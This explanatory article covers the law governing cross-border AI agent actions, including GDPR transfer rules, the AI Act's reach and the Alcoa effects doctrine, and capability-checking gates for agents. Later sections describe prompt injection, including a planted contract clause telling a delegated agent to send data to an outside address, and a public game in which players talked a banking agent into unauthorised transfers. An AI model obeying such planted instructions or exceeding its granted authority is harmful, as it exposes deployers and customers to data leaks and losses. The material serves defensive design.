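# Jurisdiction and capability requirements for AI agent actions across legal regions

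## What jurisdiction, capability and release mean for an agent's action

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions through software tools, often without a person approving each one. Agents pay invoices, change bookings and move files between systems. Much of this work crosses borders because the company, its computers, the people involved and the recipient of the money or data are often in different countries.

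Such an action might have to meet two requirements. The jurisdiction requirement is that each place whose law applies to the action's effects must allow the action. Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make rules, judge disputes or enforce decisions, and the word also means the territory or legal order that has this power. The capability requirement is that the agent must hold a valid permission covering the action. Both requirements become harder to define precisely when one follows a single action from start to finish.

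### From proposal to effect

A hypothetical retailer in Dublin sells across the European Union. It is the deployer of an AI agent (the organisation that puts the agent to work), which runs on rented servers in Virginia. Two hundred customers in France have ordered rugs from a workshop in Morocco, and a Moroccan courier needs their names and addresses to label the parcels.

The language model inside the agent reads the order file and proposes sending these 200 addresses to that courier. Nothing outside the agent has changed yet. To act on the proposal, the model has to produce a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given parameters. Here the function might be called "send file", and the parameters would be the courier's web address and the list. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation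 for the Claude models. The retailer's code reads the parameters, performs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then requests another tool or stops.

Any advance check on an action has to happen between the request and its execution. Release is the moment at which a proposed action is allowed to take effect. A gate is software outside the model that holds the action before release and allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) uses "harness" for all the software around the model. It places the decisive step in the harness, which determines the conditions under which the model's proposal changes anything.

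Whoever runs the tool controls the gap. For most tools this is the deployer, but Anthropic runs some, including web search and web fetch, on its own servers. The deployer's code usually sees calls to those tools only after they have finished, so a gate in the retailer's own code would be too late to stop them. The retailer could only decide beforehand whether to switch the tool on. This matters even for tools that seem only to read data, because a lookup that sends a customer's address to an outside mapping service discloses that address.

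Release is easily confused with approval, which can come hours earlier. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the case of a trading agent whose order is approved and then queued. Before a worker program submits the order, the agent's trading limit shrinks. A worker that relies on the earlier approval will act on an authorisation that no longer holds. The retailer could have the same problem if a manager approves the file at noon, the retailer drops the courier from its list at six in the evening, and the system releases the file by sending it at midnight. Shajari's remedy is to stamp each approval with a version number and reject it at the last boundary if the agent's authority has changed since. A prototype rejected stale orders in tests, though only at a local gateway in front of a simulated broker.

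The effect comes next. It is the change an action makes outside the agent, in this case a copy of 200 addresses on a computer in Morocco. The retailer can ask the courier to delete the copy, but it cannot undo the disclosure. Shi and DiFranzo note that, with software agents in general, an operator can roll back a code repository but cannot unsend a message, so a checkpoint placed after the message "records consent too late". They also reviewed 63 public papers and technical sources on agents. Of these, 40 clearly described how the software handles tool calls, but only 6 clearly described where a checkpoint sits. They acknowledge that undisclosed controls may well exist, but 6 is low given that they deliberately picked sources rich in this sort of detail.

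By the time of the effect, the action has touched at least four countries:

- Ireland, where the retailer has its only office and decided to use the agent
- the United States, where the agent's code runs and from which the file leaves
- France, where the customers live
- Morocco, where the courier receives and keeps the addresses

The company that developed the model may add a fifth. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list of places whose law an AI system might have to follow: where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, and where the people affected are. These are only examples, and the retailer's case also needs the data recipient's location, because European rules on sending data abroad depend on it.

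### Three powers, several states

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes the definitions from the American Law Institute's summary of US foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority "to make law applicable to persons, property, or conduct". Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to persons or things, mainly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to use the state's power to compel compliance. The summary separates the three because different rules limit each one.

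They can also belong to different states in a single case. The encyclopedia entry *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman, 2007) gives an example close to the retailer's, in which someone in one country defrauds residents of a second, who send their money to a third. The country where the fraud began and the country where it was carried out can both claim territorial jurisdiction.

The European Union's rules matter most for the 200 addresses. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies wherever the processing happens, because the retailer is established in Ireland. The Union is not a state, but Oxman applies the same principles to its law-making towards outsiders. The United States and Morocco can make rules too, for the servers and the courier in their own territory.

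Someone else could judge the dispute. Under the GDPR, a customer in Lyon may complain to the French data protection authority, and may sue the retailer in either the Irish or the French courts. In civil cases, as Oxman notes, courts often apply foreign law, and each country has choice-of-law rules for deciding when. If the terms of sale name Irish law, a French judge may have to apply Irish contract law to a dispute over the rugs. Courts rarely apply another state's law in criminal, administrative or tax cases.

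Enforcement is the kind of jurisdiction most closely tied to territory. The Irish data protection authority takes the lead because the retailer's only office is in Dublin. If a complaint substantially affects people in France alone, the French authority may handle it, but it must first tell the Irish authority, which then has three weeks to decide whether to take the case itself. Under the GDPR, whichever authority handles the case can order the retailer to suspend the flow of data to Morocco. No European authority may send its officials into the data centre in Virginia, or to the courier's office to wipe a disk. Oxman states the general rule that a state may not perform a governmental act in another state's territory without that state's consent. The suspension order works because the authority can reach the retailer, and the retailer can stop its own agent. The order does much less about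 the copy already in Morocco, which only the Moroccan authorities could seize or compel the courier to delete.

In a similar real case from 2000, a Paris court ruled that Yahoo!, an American company, had to act against sales of Nazi memorabilia on its auction site. Complying meant changing servers in the United States, where most of the intended users also were. According to Oxman, French courts were applying French law to content that they found had effects in France, whereas US courts generally look for activity aimed at the place where the court sits.

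The jurisdiction requirement concerns the first of the three powers, what the applicable rules allow, and not whether anyone can punish a breach. A deployer that consults only the law of states able to fine it manages its legal exposure but may still be breaking the law elsewhere.

### Two senses of "capability"

In computer security, a capability is a permission that its holder can present and a machine can check. It specifies the operations allowed, their targets and their limits. The retailer's agent might hold a capability to send name and address fields to couriers on the approved list, for paid orders, up to 500 a day, until the end of December. CapScope, a research system that Shajari describes, uses capabilities like this. It sets an overall ceiling for a task, gives each agent its own capabilities, stores them where the model cannot alter them, and checks every tool call against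 the calling agent's capabilities.

In most writing about AI, though, "capability" means what a system is able to do. Shajari's paper uses the word in both senses within a few pages. Calling the second sense "technical ability" avoids much confusion, because an agent can have either kind of capability without the other.

Shajari separates three things that people often confuse. Technical capability is the set of actions an agent could produce given its model, tools, credentials and environment. Its assigned role is the job its instructions describe. Its operational authority is what the person or organisation behind it has actually allowed. This authority consists of a declared ceiling $A$ and the effective authority $A_{\text{eff}}$ that current evidence and policy justify at a given moment. The paper requires $A_{\text{eff}} \preceq A$, which means that every request allowed under the effective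 authority must also be allowed under the ceiling. Neither technical capability nor role appears in that condition, so an agent gains no authority by becoming more capable or being assigned a broader role.

The retailer's agent has a file-sending tool and the customer database, so it has the technical ability to send every address to anyone with a web server. Its instructions give it the role of dispatch assistant, which probably makes a stray transfer less likely. But as Shajari points out, instructions by themselves are not an enforceable boundary, because a model told to be a research analyst can still put together a valid order to a broker. The limits on the agent's authority should stop the stray transfer, provided that something outside the model checks them.

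Work on company IT systems also separates capability from permission. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run such systems, notes that an agent limited to reading data becomes more capable when it chooses its own diagnostic queries, but still has no power to change anything. It also describes the reverse, a simple controller that may carry out one pre-approved repair but has no general ability to diagnose faults. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), written inside a large company for its own reviews, uses two five-level scales, one for what an agent can inherently do and one for the autonomy it may have.

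Even a genuine permission is not always enough to allow an action it covers. In another of Shajari's examples, a trading agent has standing permission to place orders of up to $10,000 and proposes one for $8,000. If company policy requires compliance clearance for that order, the agent must still wait for it. If someone then withdraws the clearance, the agent may not place the order, even though its standing permission has not changed.

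### Why neither requirement covers the other

Suppose the retailer's operations manager puts the Moroccan courier on the approved list, and the agent has a capability that covers all customer addresses. The agent then proposes to send the courier the entire French customer file, including people who never ordered a rug. The capability is valid and covers this action, but the retailer that granted it cannot waive European Union law. Under that law, personal data may leave the Union if the European Commission has found that the destination protects it adequately, if the sender has arranged safeguards such as standard contract clauses, or if one of a few exceptions applies, such as when the transfer is necessary to carry out a customer's own contract. If there is no Commission decision for Morocco and nobody has signed any clauses, the contract exception might cover the customers waiting for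 rugs, but it cannot cover the rest of the file.

The reverse can also happen. A customer in Lyon orders one rug, and a courier outside the Union needs her address to deliver it. The contract exception plausibly covers that single transfer. But if the retailer has limited its agent to couriers inside the Union because of lost parcels, the agent may not make the transfer, even though no law forbids it.

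The retailer could write the law into the capability by limiting the approved list to couriers to whom it may lawfully send data. This is sensible, and Shajari's design allows it, since regulatory rules can be among the policies that shape an agent's authority. The jurisdiction and capability requirements would still be separate, because different people set them for different reasons and revise them at different times. If the Commission repeals or suspends a finding of adequate protection, for example, the law changes that day while the capability stays the same.

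An agent's permissions sometimes matter in law. The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes a breach of security that leads to unauthorised disclosure, so an agent that exceeds its permission by disclosing personal data may create a legal problem that the same disclosure, properly permitted, would not have caused. That link depends on this particular rule. An agent that books a courier for €600 with a limit of €500 also exceeds its permission, but normally no law would forbid the booking.

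People who want agents to respect both foreign law and their own permissions disagree about how to achieve this. Some want a gate to check every consequential action before release and allow it only if the agent holds a capability for it and the law of each place concerned permits it. Others would control where AI systems run and who may use them, instead of checking each action. A third group, whose research Kolt and colleagues survey, wants agents to work out which law applies and follow it themselves. The last group would let the action go ahead and have courts and regulators decide afterwards who is responsible.

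## How a country's law reaches an action taken from abroad

The retailer's file travels from Virginia to Morocco without passing through France, but it contains the addresses of people who live in France. Whether French or European law may govern the transfer depends on the grounds on which a state can regulate conduct outside its borders. The grounds that matter most for agents are territory, nationality and effects.

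Territorial jurisdiction covers both the place where an act starts and the place where it takes effect. If someone fires a rifle across a border and kills a person on the other side, both states may prosecute. The United States and Morocco can make rules for the servers and the courier on the same basis.

A country can apply its law to its nationals when they are abroad. In Blackmer v. United States (1932), the US Supreme Court upheld fines against an American living in Paris who had ignored a summons to come home and testify. Companies have a nationality too, usually that of the country that registered them. An AI agent has no nationality, so this basis for jurisdiction depends on the deployer's. Ireland, for example, could regulate how an Irish retailer uses an agent anywhere in the world.

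The effects ground allows a state to regulate foreigners acting abroad if their conduct has consequences inside the state. An economic consequence, such as a rise in prices, may be enough without any physical effect. This ground is the most contested, because in a connected economy almost any action has some consequence almost everywhere.

### Alcoa and the limits on effects

The leading case is *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), a US antitrust case usually called *Alcoa*. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade but doesn't specify where the parties must make them. In 1909 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to acts in Central America, reasoning that the law of the place where someone acts decides whether the act is lawful. In *Alcoa*, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the Act to agreements made abroad. Its decision was final because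 too few Supreme Court justices could sit on the case.

Aluminium producers from several European countries and Canada set up a Swiss company, the Alliance, to hold down output. Their 1931 agreement gave each member a quota, but metal shipped to the United States did not count towards it. A new agreement in 1936 made members pay a royalty on anything they produced above their quotas, and the members agreed that shipments to the United States would now count. All the signatories were foreign and signed abroad.

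Judge Learned Hand, writing for the court, called it settled law that a state may impose liability even on foreigners "for conduct outside its borders that has consequences within its borders". But he noted that almost any cut in supply in Europe or South America might have repercussions in the United States, and he thought Congress could not have meant to outlaw them all. He therefore required that the parties had intended to affect American imports, and assumed for the sake of argument that the agreement must also have actually affected them.

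The government did not have to prove the second condition. Once it had proved intent, Hand said, the Canadian company had to show that the agreement had no effect. Average imports had risen from about 15 million pounds in 1932–35 to about 33 million from 1936 to early 1938, and the trial judge had concluded that the agreement did no material harm. Hand thought the rise proved nothing, since American production had grown even faster. The company lost because it had not shown that the agreement had no effect.

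In earlier cases, foreign defendants had sent people into the United States to carry out part of their plan. Hand thought this made no legal difference, because a human agent is "merely an animate means of executing his principal's purposes" and counts the same as an inanimate one. By that reasoning, it should not matter whether a deployer uses a clerk or a program. His opinion is less helpful when an AI agent picks a foreign target that its deployer never thought of, because it is then hard to say whose intent counts.

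In 1982, Congress tightened the test for applying the Sherman Act to foreign trade. Except for imports, the Act now covers such conduct only if it has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable" effect on American commerce and that effect gives rise to the claim. Foreseeability suits AI agents better than intent does, because a court can ask what a reasonable deployer would have expected. In Empagran (2004), the Supreme Court applied the 1982 statute to a worldwide vitamin price-fixing scheme and rejected claims by foreign buyers whose losses were independent of any harm in the United States.

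American courts have been less consistent about how much weight to give other countries' interests. In Timberlane (1976), a federal appeals court in California decided that judges should balance those interests against American ones. The American Law Institute's 1987 restatement of foreign relations law went further and treated reasonableness as a separate limit on jurisdiction. But in Hartford Fire (1993), the Supreme Court let a case against London reinsurers go ahead, although British law allowed what they had done, because they could have obeyed both countries' laws. The institute's 2018 restatement requires instead a "genuine connection" between a country and what it regulates, which a substantial effect can supply. Judges may still read a statute narrowly out of respect for other countries. In Morrison (2010), a securities case, the Supreme Court confirmed that a federal statute applies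 only within the United States unless it clearly indicates otherwise, so domestic effects alone do not extend it to conduct abroad.

The EU's Court of Justice accepted in Intel (2017) that EU competition law covers conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU.

Under a test like that, disclosing 200 addresses might not count as a substantial effect on France. But European legislators wrote separate tests of reach into the GDPR and the EU's AI Act instead of relying on general doctrine, and neither test sets a minimum size.

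### Two European tests applied to the retailer

The first test in Article 3 of the European Union's GDPR is whether the processing happens "in the context of the activities of an establishment" in the Union. The Dublin retailer meets this test because filling orders is part of what its Dublin office does. The regulation therefore covers the retailer wherever its servers are, even though software chose to send the file.

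If the retailer is in Boston and has no office in the Union, Article 3 applies only when it offers goods or services to people in the Union, even for free, or monitors their behaviour there. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the Union's data protection authorities, calls this the targeting criterion. A shop with a French-language site, prices in euros and delivery to Lyon is offering goods to people in the Union, but according to the regulation's preamble, having a site that is accessible from France is not enough on its own. The retailer would be monitoring behaviour if the agent tracked what French visitors do online, for example to predict who will buy a second rug.

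An agent could by itself change whether a foreign law applies to a company. Suppose a Boston rug company that sells only to Americans tells its agent to find new customers, and the agent starts emailing offers to people in Lyon. The company has then arguably begun to offer goods in the European Union, although nobody at the company decided to.

It is unclear whether Article 3 covers the courier. The courier offers nothing to the French customers, but the article also covers a company that handles data on someone else's behalf if the work is related to an offer. Labelling the retailer's parcels may count as related work.

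The AI Act uses a different test for foreign companies. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* covers deployers established or located in the Union, so it also applies to the Dublin retailer. Article 2(1)(c) extends this to deployers and providers (roughly, the companies that develop and market AI systems) in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

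Whether the Act applies to the Boston retailer depends on the word "used", which the Act does not define. If the agent writes delivery messages in French and customers in Lyon read them, its output is plainly used in the Union. The address file is a harder case because the agent's output is a decision to send data, which the courier acts on in Morocco before a parcel arrives in Lyon. One could say that the courier uses the output in Morocco. But the Act's definition of an AI system mentions decisions that can influence physical environments, so one could also argue that the output is used in Lyon.

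A second difficulty is that the Act's preamble and Article 2(1)(c) word this rule differently. Recital 22, the part of the preamble that explains the rule, says it is meant to stop companies in the Union from avoiding the Act by, for example, hiring a foreign firm to do high-risk work with an AI system and send back the results. The recital extends the rule to output that is "intended to be used" in the Union, but Article 2(1)(c) does not mention intention. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024), an article from the law firm White & Case, treats this difference as material and finds the Act's approach much broader than the GDPR's targeting test.

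A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, so the Act may apply even to output that reaches the Union by accident. Svantesson, in *AI and Private International Law*, thinks the rule may go further than its drafters intended. His example is an AI system outside Europe that generates new sounds for music software. If someone in the Union ends up using the sounds, the Act would apply to a harmless product with hardly any link to Europe.

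Coming under the Act does not mean having much to do under it yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, give these dates:

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| First eight bans, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
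| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules, with enforcement of the rules then applying | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late, with only one published by October 2026. Sending parcels is not on the high-risk list. The Dublin retailer must comply with the Act's bans and take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but the Act currently sets no conditions on sending 200 addresses to Morocco. If the same agent sorted job applications, the high-risk rules would cover that work from December 2027.

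### What must be in place before data leaves

Few laws are as explicit as Chapter V of the GDPR about what must happen before an action crosses a border. Personal data may go to a country outside the European Economic Area (the European Union plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) only if the sender complies with the chapter. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, explains in *Lignes directrices sur les transferts internationaux de données personnelles* that data can move freely inside the area as long as the sender respects the regulation's general duties. Sending the file to a courier in Oslo would therefore not require compliance with Chapter V.

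An exporter first looks for an adequacy decision under Article 45, which is the Commission's finding that a country, or a territory or sector within it, provides adequate protection. The Commission has to consider the country's surveillance laws, its courts and whether it has an independent regulator. It publishes a list of its decisions, reviews each at least every four years, and can repeal one, though not retroactively. *Transfers of Personal Data to Third Countries or International Organisations*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, says that a transfer covered by a decision in force is the same as one within the Union.

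Putting the customer file on a server in Virginia is already a transfer, so the retailer needs a legal basis for it even before the courier is involved. A Commission decision of July 2023 covers American companies that have joined the Data Privacy Framework. The Court of Justice struck down two earlier decisions of this kind, in 2015 and 2020, in cases that began with complaints by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. The Union's General Court upheld the current decision in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*).

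The future of the EU-US Data Privacy Framework is still in dispute. In Trump v. Slaughter, the US Supreme Court ruled on the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices the framework. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), by noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, argues that the agency may no longer be independent and that this has major implications for transfers. But in November 2026, American and European officials said that the ruling did not threaten the framework (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). A retailer can rely on the framework while it stands, but it would be wise to have another legal basis for transfers ready.

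If the Commission has made no decision for Morocco, the retailer has to rely on the safeguards in Article 46. Usually, the retailer and courier would both sign standard contract clauses that the Commission has adopted. Corporate groups can use binding internal rules, and companies can rely on approved codes of conduct or certification schemes. Whichever safeguard they choose, the people whose data is transferred must have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies.

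In its 2020 Schrems II judgment, the Court of Justice upheld the clauses but pointed out that a contract does not bind the government of the country receiving the data, so signing them may not be enough. The exporter must check for each transfer, with the recipient's help if necessary, whether that country's law and practice give the data protection essentially equivalent to the Union's. If they do not, the exporter must add measures that close the gap, and if none can, it must suspend the transfer or not begin it. Encrypting the data and keeping the key in Europe works for a backup that nobody abroad needs to read, but it would not help the retailer, because the courier has to read the addresses to print the labels.

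Article 49 lists exceptions for when neither route is available. They cover transfers made with the person's explicit consent after a warning about the risks, and transfers needed for a contract with that person, for legal claims or to protect someone's vital interests. If no listed exception applies, an exporter may still make a one-off transfer that concerns few people and serves a compelling interest, but it must tell the regulator each time. The Data Protection Commission advises exporters to try to put safeguards in place before using any exception.

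The regulation's preamble describes the contract exception as covering occasional transfers. A single rug order probably qualifies, but permission to send up to 500 customer addresses a day for months looks routine, and the retailer should then sign the clauses. An agent can easily miss this because each transfer it proposes may look occasional even when the series is not.

Chapter V's conditions also apply to onward transfers, such as the courier passing the addresses to a subcontractor in Senegal.

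Much of this work can be finished long before any file moves. Whether the Commission's list includes a country and whether a contract has been signed are yes-or-no questions. The Schrems II assessment takes legal judgment, but a lawyer can make it once for the courier and revisit it when Moroccan law changes. The exceptions are harder to settle in advance because they depend on facts about each customer and order.

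### The duty of the state where an action starts

The effects ground gives power to the state where harm is felt. International law also places a duty on the state the harm comes from. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that damaged land in Washington State. The International Court of Justice held more generally in Corfu Channel (1949) that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence, meaning that a state must take reasonable steps but does not breach the duty merely because harm happens.

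Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues that the duty extends to AI agents. Many agents act online, so the harm they do can easily cross borders. A state that allows companies to develop or deploy agents on its territory should therefore try to prevent or reduce harm to other states and the companies and individuals in them, whether an agent malfunctions or somebody misuses it.

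The article says only that international law "arguably" imposes this duty, and the caution is justified because governments disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. France and the Netherlands have said that it does, while Britain and Israel doubt it. Just Security adds that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that states usually answer only for foreseeable harm. Attribution seems a less serious problem here, because a state breaches this duty by its own failure to act, whoever caused the harm. Foreseeability is an obstacle, though harm should become easier to foresee as developers publish more about how agents fail.

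Even if the duty were firmly established, it would bind states, not retailers, and a leak of 200 addresses is far less serious than the damage in the older cases. The duty matters in practice mainly as a reason for Ireland or the United States to pass laws on agents that act abroad. Those laws would bind the retailer in the ordinary way, through territory or nationality.

### When a law applies but nobody can enforce it

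In Alcoa, Hand declined to assume that Congress wanted to "punish all whom its courts can catch" for conduct without consequences in the United States. He was thinking of a defendant whom a court can reach but whose conduct the law does not cover. With AI agents, the law will probably often cover the conduct when the court cannot reach the deployer, since software can affect people in countries where its deployer has no office, staff or money.

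In 2022 the French data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, €20 million under the GDPR, which it applied through the monitoring test. The next year it added €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it was complying. The company had no establishment in the Union, and American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign fines. The Boston retailer would be in much the same position, because European law would apply to its French sales but an authority might have no assets to seize.

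Svantesson says states are generally quick to claim jurisdiction but reluctant to enforce each other's judgments. One answer is to make foreign companies appoint a representative in the EU, as the AI Act does for foreign providers of high-risk systems. That gives regulators someone to deal with, but Svantesson doubts it could work worldwide, because a small online seller cannot pay for a representative in every country where it has customers.

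His own proposal ties the right to regulate online conduct to what he calls market sovereignty. A state could claim jurisdiction where it can effectively take "market destroying measures", such as cutting a seller off from its customers. The laws that apply would then be much closer to those a state can enforce. The proposal would also favour countries with many buyers. France could shut the Boston retailer out of a market the retailer values, while Morocco, where the retailer sells nothing, would have a weak claim even though the addresses are on a Moroccan computer.

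## The case for checking the agent's capability before each action

A European regulator may be unable to collect a fine from the retailer in Boston, but the retailer can always stop its own agent from sending a file. Some researchers and companies want this kind of block to be the main control on agents. They argue that an agent should act only with permission someone has granted in advance, and that software outside the model should check for that permission before every action, regardless of the model's own assessment of what is allowed.

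A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so a sentence hidden in a supplier's email can work as an order, an attack called prompt injection. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, point out that a rule in the agent's instructions relies on the same fallible model to interpret the task and enforce its own limits. Training makes a bad action less likely but doesn't rule it out. A gate that compares the request with a written permission gives the same answer however persuasive the email was, and the deployer can change a limit without retraining anything.

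An ordinary password or access token is also a check outside the model, but it usually allows too much. Millstone and colleagues describe an agent assigned to summarise issues from one engineering project, using a credential that can read many. The server treats every read as valid, although the organisation meant to allow access to only one project. An employee with the same login would normally open only what the job needed, but an agent can collect every record it can access.

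Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and concluded that authorisation should be decided at each tool call. The decision should depend on whether the right person authorised that specific action for that task, which a valid credential does not establish. They found few documented deployments in which every consequential action could reliably be traced to a person, kept within what that person delegated, and contested afterwards.

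The argument also has a legal version. The law of agency uses duties and penalties to keep people who act for others within their authority. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues that software allows a different and arguably stronger form of control. An agent reaches other systems through APIs, the interfaces through which one program accepts requests from another, and a server can refuse a request that the server's owner has not allowed.

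### An old idea from operating systems

The idea is much older than language models. In 1966 Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT proposed that computers running several people's programs at once should give each program a list of capabilities. Each entry identified an object, such as a section of memory, and what the program could do with it, such as read or run it. A program could not use anything missing from its list, and only the operating system could edit the list.

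In a 1988 essay on the "confused deputy", Norm Hardy explained what goes wrong without such lists. A company let its compiler, a program that translates code, write usage statistics to a system directory that also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's right.

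With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler permission to write to the file along with the file's name, and the user didn't have that permission. An AI agent is in much the same position as the compiler. If a stranger emails the Dublin retailer's agent and asks for the customer file, the agent can read and send it even though the stranger has no right to it. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a form of Hardy's problem, in which untrusted text causes the agent to act with its user's authority.

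Later systems adapted capabilities to networks. Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, are credentials that any holder can restrict further. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) mentions agent infrastructure, inspired by macaroons and a similar scheme called UCAN, that carries limits along chains of agents.

### How the Open Agent Passport decides

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes one of the most completely specified gates for agents, the Open Agent Passport. The passport is a signed credential that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. A sample passport lets a research agent fetch web pages, read files and charge up to $5,000 per payment. Before each tool call, the gate goes through these steps:

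1. It checks the passport's status. If the passport is not active, for example because somebody has suspended it, the gate denies the call.
2. It checks that the passport lists the capability the call needs.
3. It looks up the policy for that capability, a set of rules for one kind of action, such as refunds. If there is no policy, the gate fails closed, meaning that it denies the call because it cannot complete a required check.
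4. It compares the passport's assurance level with the minimum in the policy. The level records how thoroughly somebody has verified who is behind the agent, from no outside check at all up to government identity documents and bank statements.
5. It tests the policy's rules one at a time. Each rule is a reason to refuse. The refund policy, for instance, refuses an amount over the limit, an unsupported currency or an unlisted reason.
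6. If the passport requires approval, the gate escalates the call to a person. Otherwise it allows the call.

The gate signs a record of every outcome. No step uses a language model. The rules only compare numbers and look items up in lists, so the same inputs always produce the same decision and the check always finishes.

The Dublin retailer could use the passport to control the transfer of the 200 addresses. The agent would need an active passport with a capability for exporting data, and the policy would have to block files of more than 500 addresses and transfers to couriers not on the approved list. The gate would also stop the midnight transfer to a courier removed from the list at six, because it checks the current limits rather than the manager's earlier approval.

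The published software does not implement the escalation step, so deployers have to build it themselves. The design also assumes that the surrounding software calls the gate every time, so an attacker who controls that software can skip the gate.

### What the tests of gates show

The check took a median of 53 milliseconds on the company's servers across 1,000 requests, not counting network time. Tool calls typically take from 200 milliseconds to several seconds, so few deployers would notice the delay.

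The security test was a public game in which players tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers, with a $5,000 prize at the top level. At the lowest level, where the policy accepted any recipient and set high limits, players succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). At the top level, where the policy was restrictive, none of 879 attempts succeeded. Uchibeke discloses having founded APort Technologies, which develops the passport software and runs the game.

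Both levels used the same model and gate, and only the policy differed. The permissive gate allowed 581 of the 586 requests that reached it, so 74.6% is a reasonable estimate of how often players could beat the model alone. The zero under the restrictive policy is harder to interpret because Uchibeke describes that policy in two ways. In one place it has no capabilities and a limit of $0, so the gate would refuse every transfer and nobody could have won. Elsewhere it allows transfers to listed recipients within limits, which would make the result more impressive.

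On either description, the test shows that persuading the model does not change the gate's decision. The results count only attacks, so they don't measure how much useful work the gate would block. Players also chose their own level, so the two groups may have differed.

Millstone and colleagues ran a more informative comparison, giving agents the same tasks with and without a gate. They tested four models on simulated versions of two office systems, Jira and ServiceNow. A run counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in its answer or a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the gate cut the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. It also cut the share of tasks that agents completed from 79.1% to 60.9%. But many of the completions without the gate had involved a breach, and the share of tasks completed both usefully and safely rose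 by about 22 percentage points with it. These researchers also have a commercial interest, since they work for Redpanda Data, which has a production version of the gate. Still, they report the drop in completed tasks, which the passport test leaves out.

### Passing a permission to another agent

Agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents, but the first version of the passport has no rules for this. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a gate for delegation, which means passing some or all of a capability to another agent.

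In the main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent delegates the formatting of the summary to a second agent. Somebody has planted an instruction in the contract to send all the restrictive covenants to an outside web address before formatting. The formatting agent reads this instruction and may well follow it.

DelegateGuard allows an action $a$ under a capability $c$ only if all of these hold:

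$$h_a = \text{holder}(c),\quad p_a \preceq \text{purpose}(c),\quad o_a \in \text{operations}(c)$$

$$L_a \subseteq \text{labels}(c),\quad s_a \in \text{destinations}(c),\quad \text{lineage}(c)\ \text{is active}$$

$h_a$ is the agent proposing the action, $p_a$ its purpose, $o_a$ the operation, $L_a$ the labels on the data it would move and $s_a$ the destination. The symbol $\preceq$ means that the purpose is the permitted one or part of it, as formatting a summary is part of summarising. The lineage is the chain of capabilities leading back to what the user first granted, and it is active only if nobody has revoked any link.

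The table runs two requests from the formatting agent through these conditions, assuming that it gives formatting as its purpose both times.

| Condition | What the capability allows | Send the summary to the user | Send the covenants to the outside address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | The formatting agent | Met | Met |
| Purpose | Formatting the summary | Met | Met |
| Operation | Transform or transmit | Met | Met |
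| Data labels | Confidential contract text | Met | Met |
| Destination | The reply to the user | Met | Not met |
| Lineage | Every link still active | Met | Met |
| Decision | | Allow | Deny |

The gate denies the second request because the outside address is not among the permitted destinations, so it doesn't have to detect that the planted clause is an attack. If the user cancels the whole task while the formatting agent is still working, the gate also denies the first request, because the chain behind its capability is no longer active.

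The formatting agent's capability is narrower than that of the agent that delegated to it, which could also read, delegate and write to an internal destination. DelegateGuard enforces this narrowing for every delegation. The new capability's purpose must fall within the old one's purpose, and its labels, operations and destinations must be subsets of the old one's. A counter of remaining delegations must also decrease, so that chains cannot grow indefinitely.

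If an agent could widen a permission while passing it on, the original limits would be worthless. An agent that may only reply to the user could create a helper that may write to anyone, and ask the helper to send the file. Property law has a similar rule, that nobody can give what they do not have. With the rule in place, the destinations at each step satisfy

$$S_n \subseteq S_{n-1} \subseteq \dots \subseteq S_0,$$

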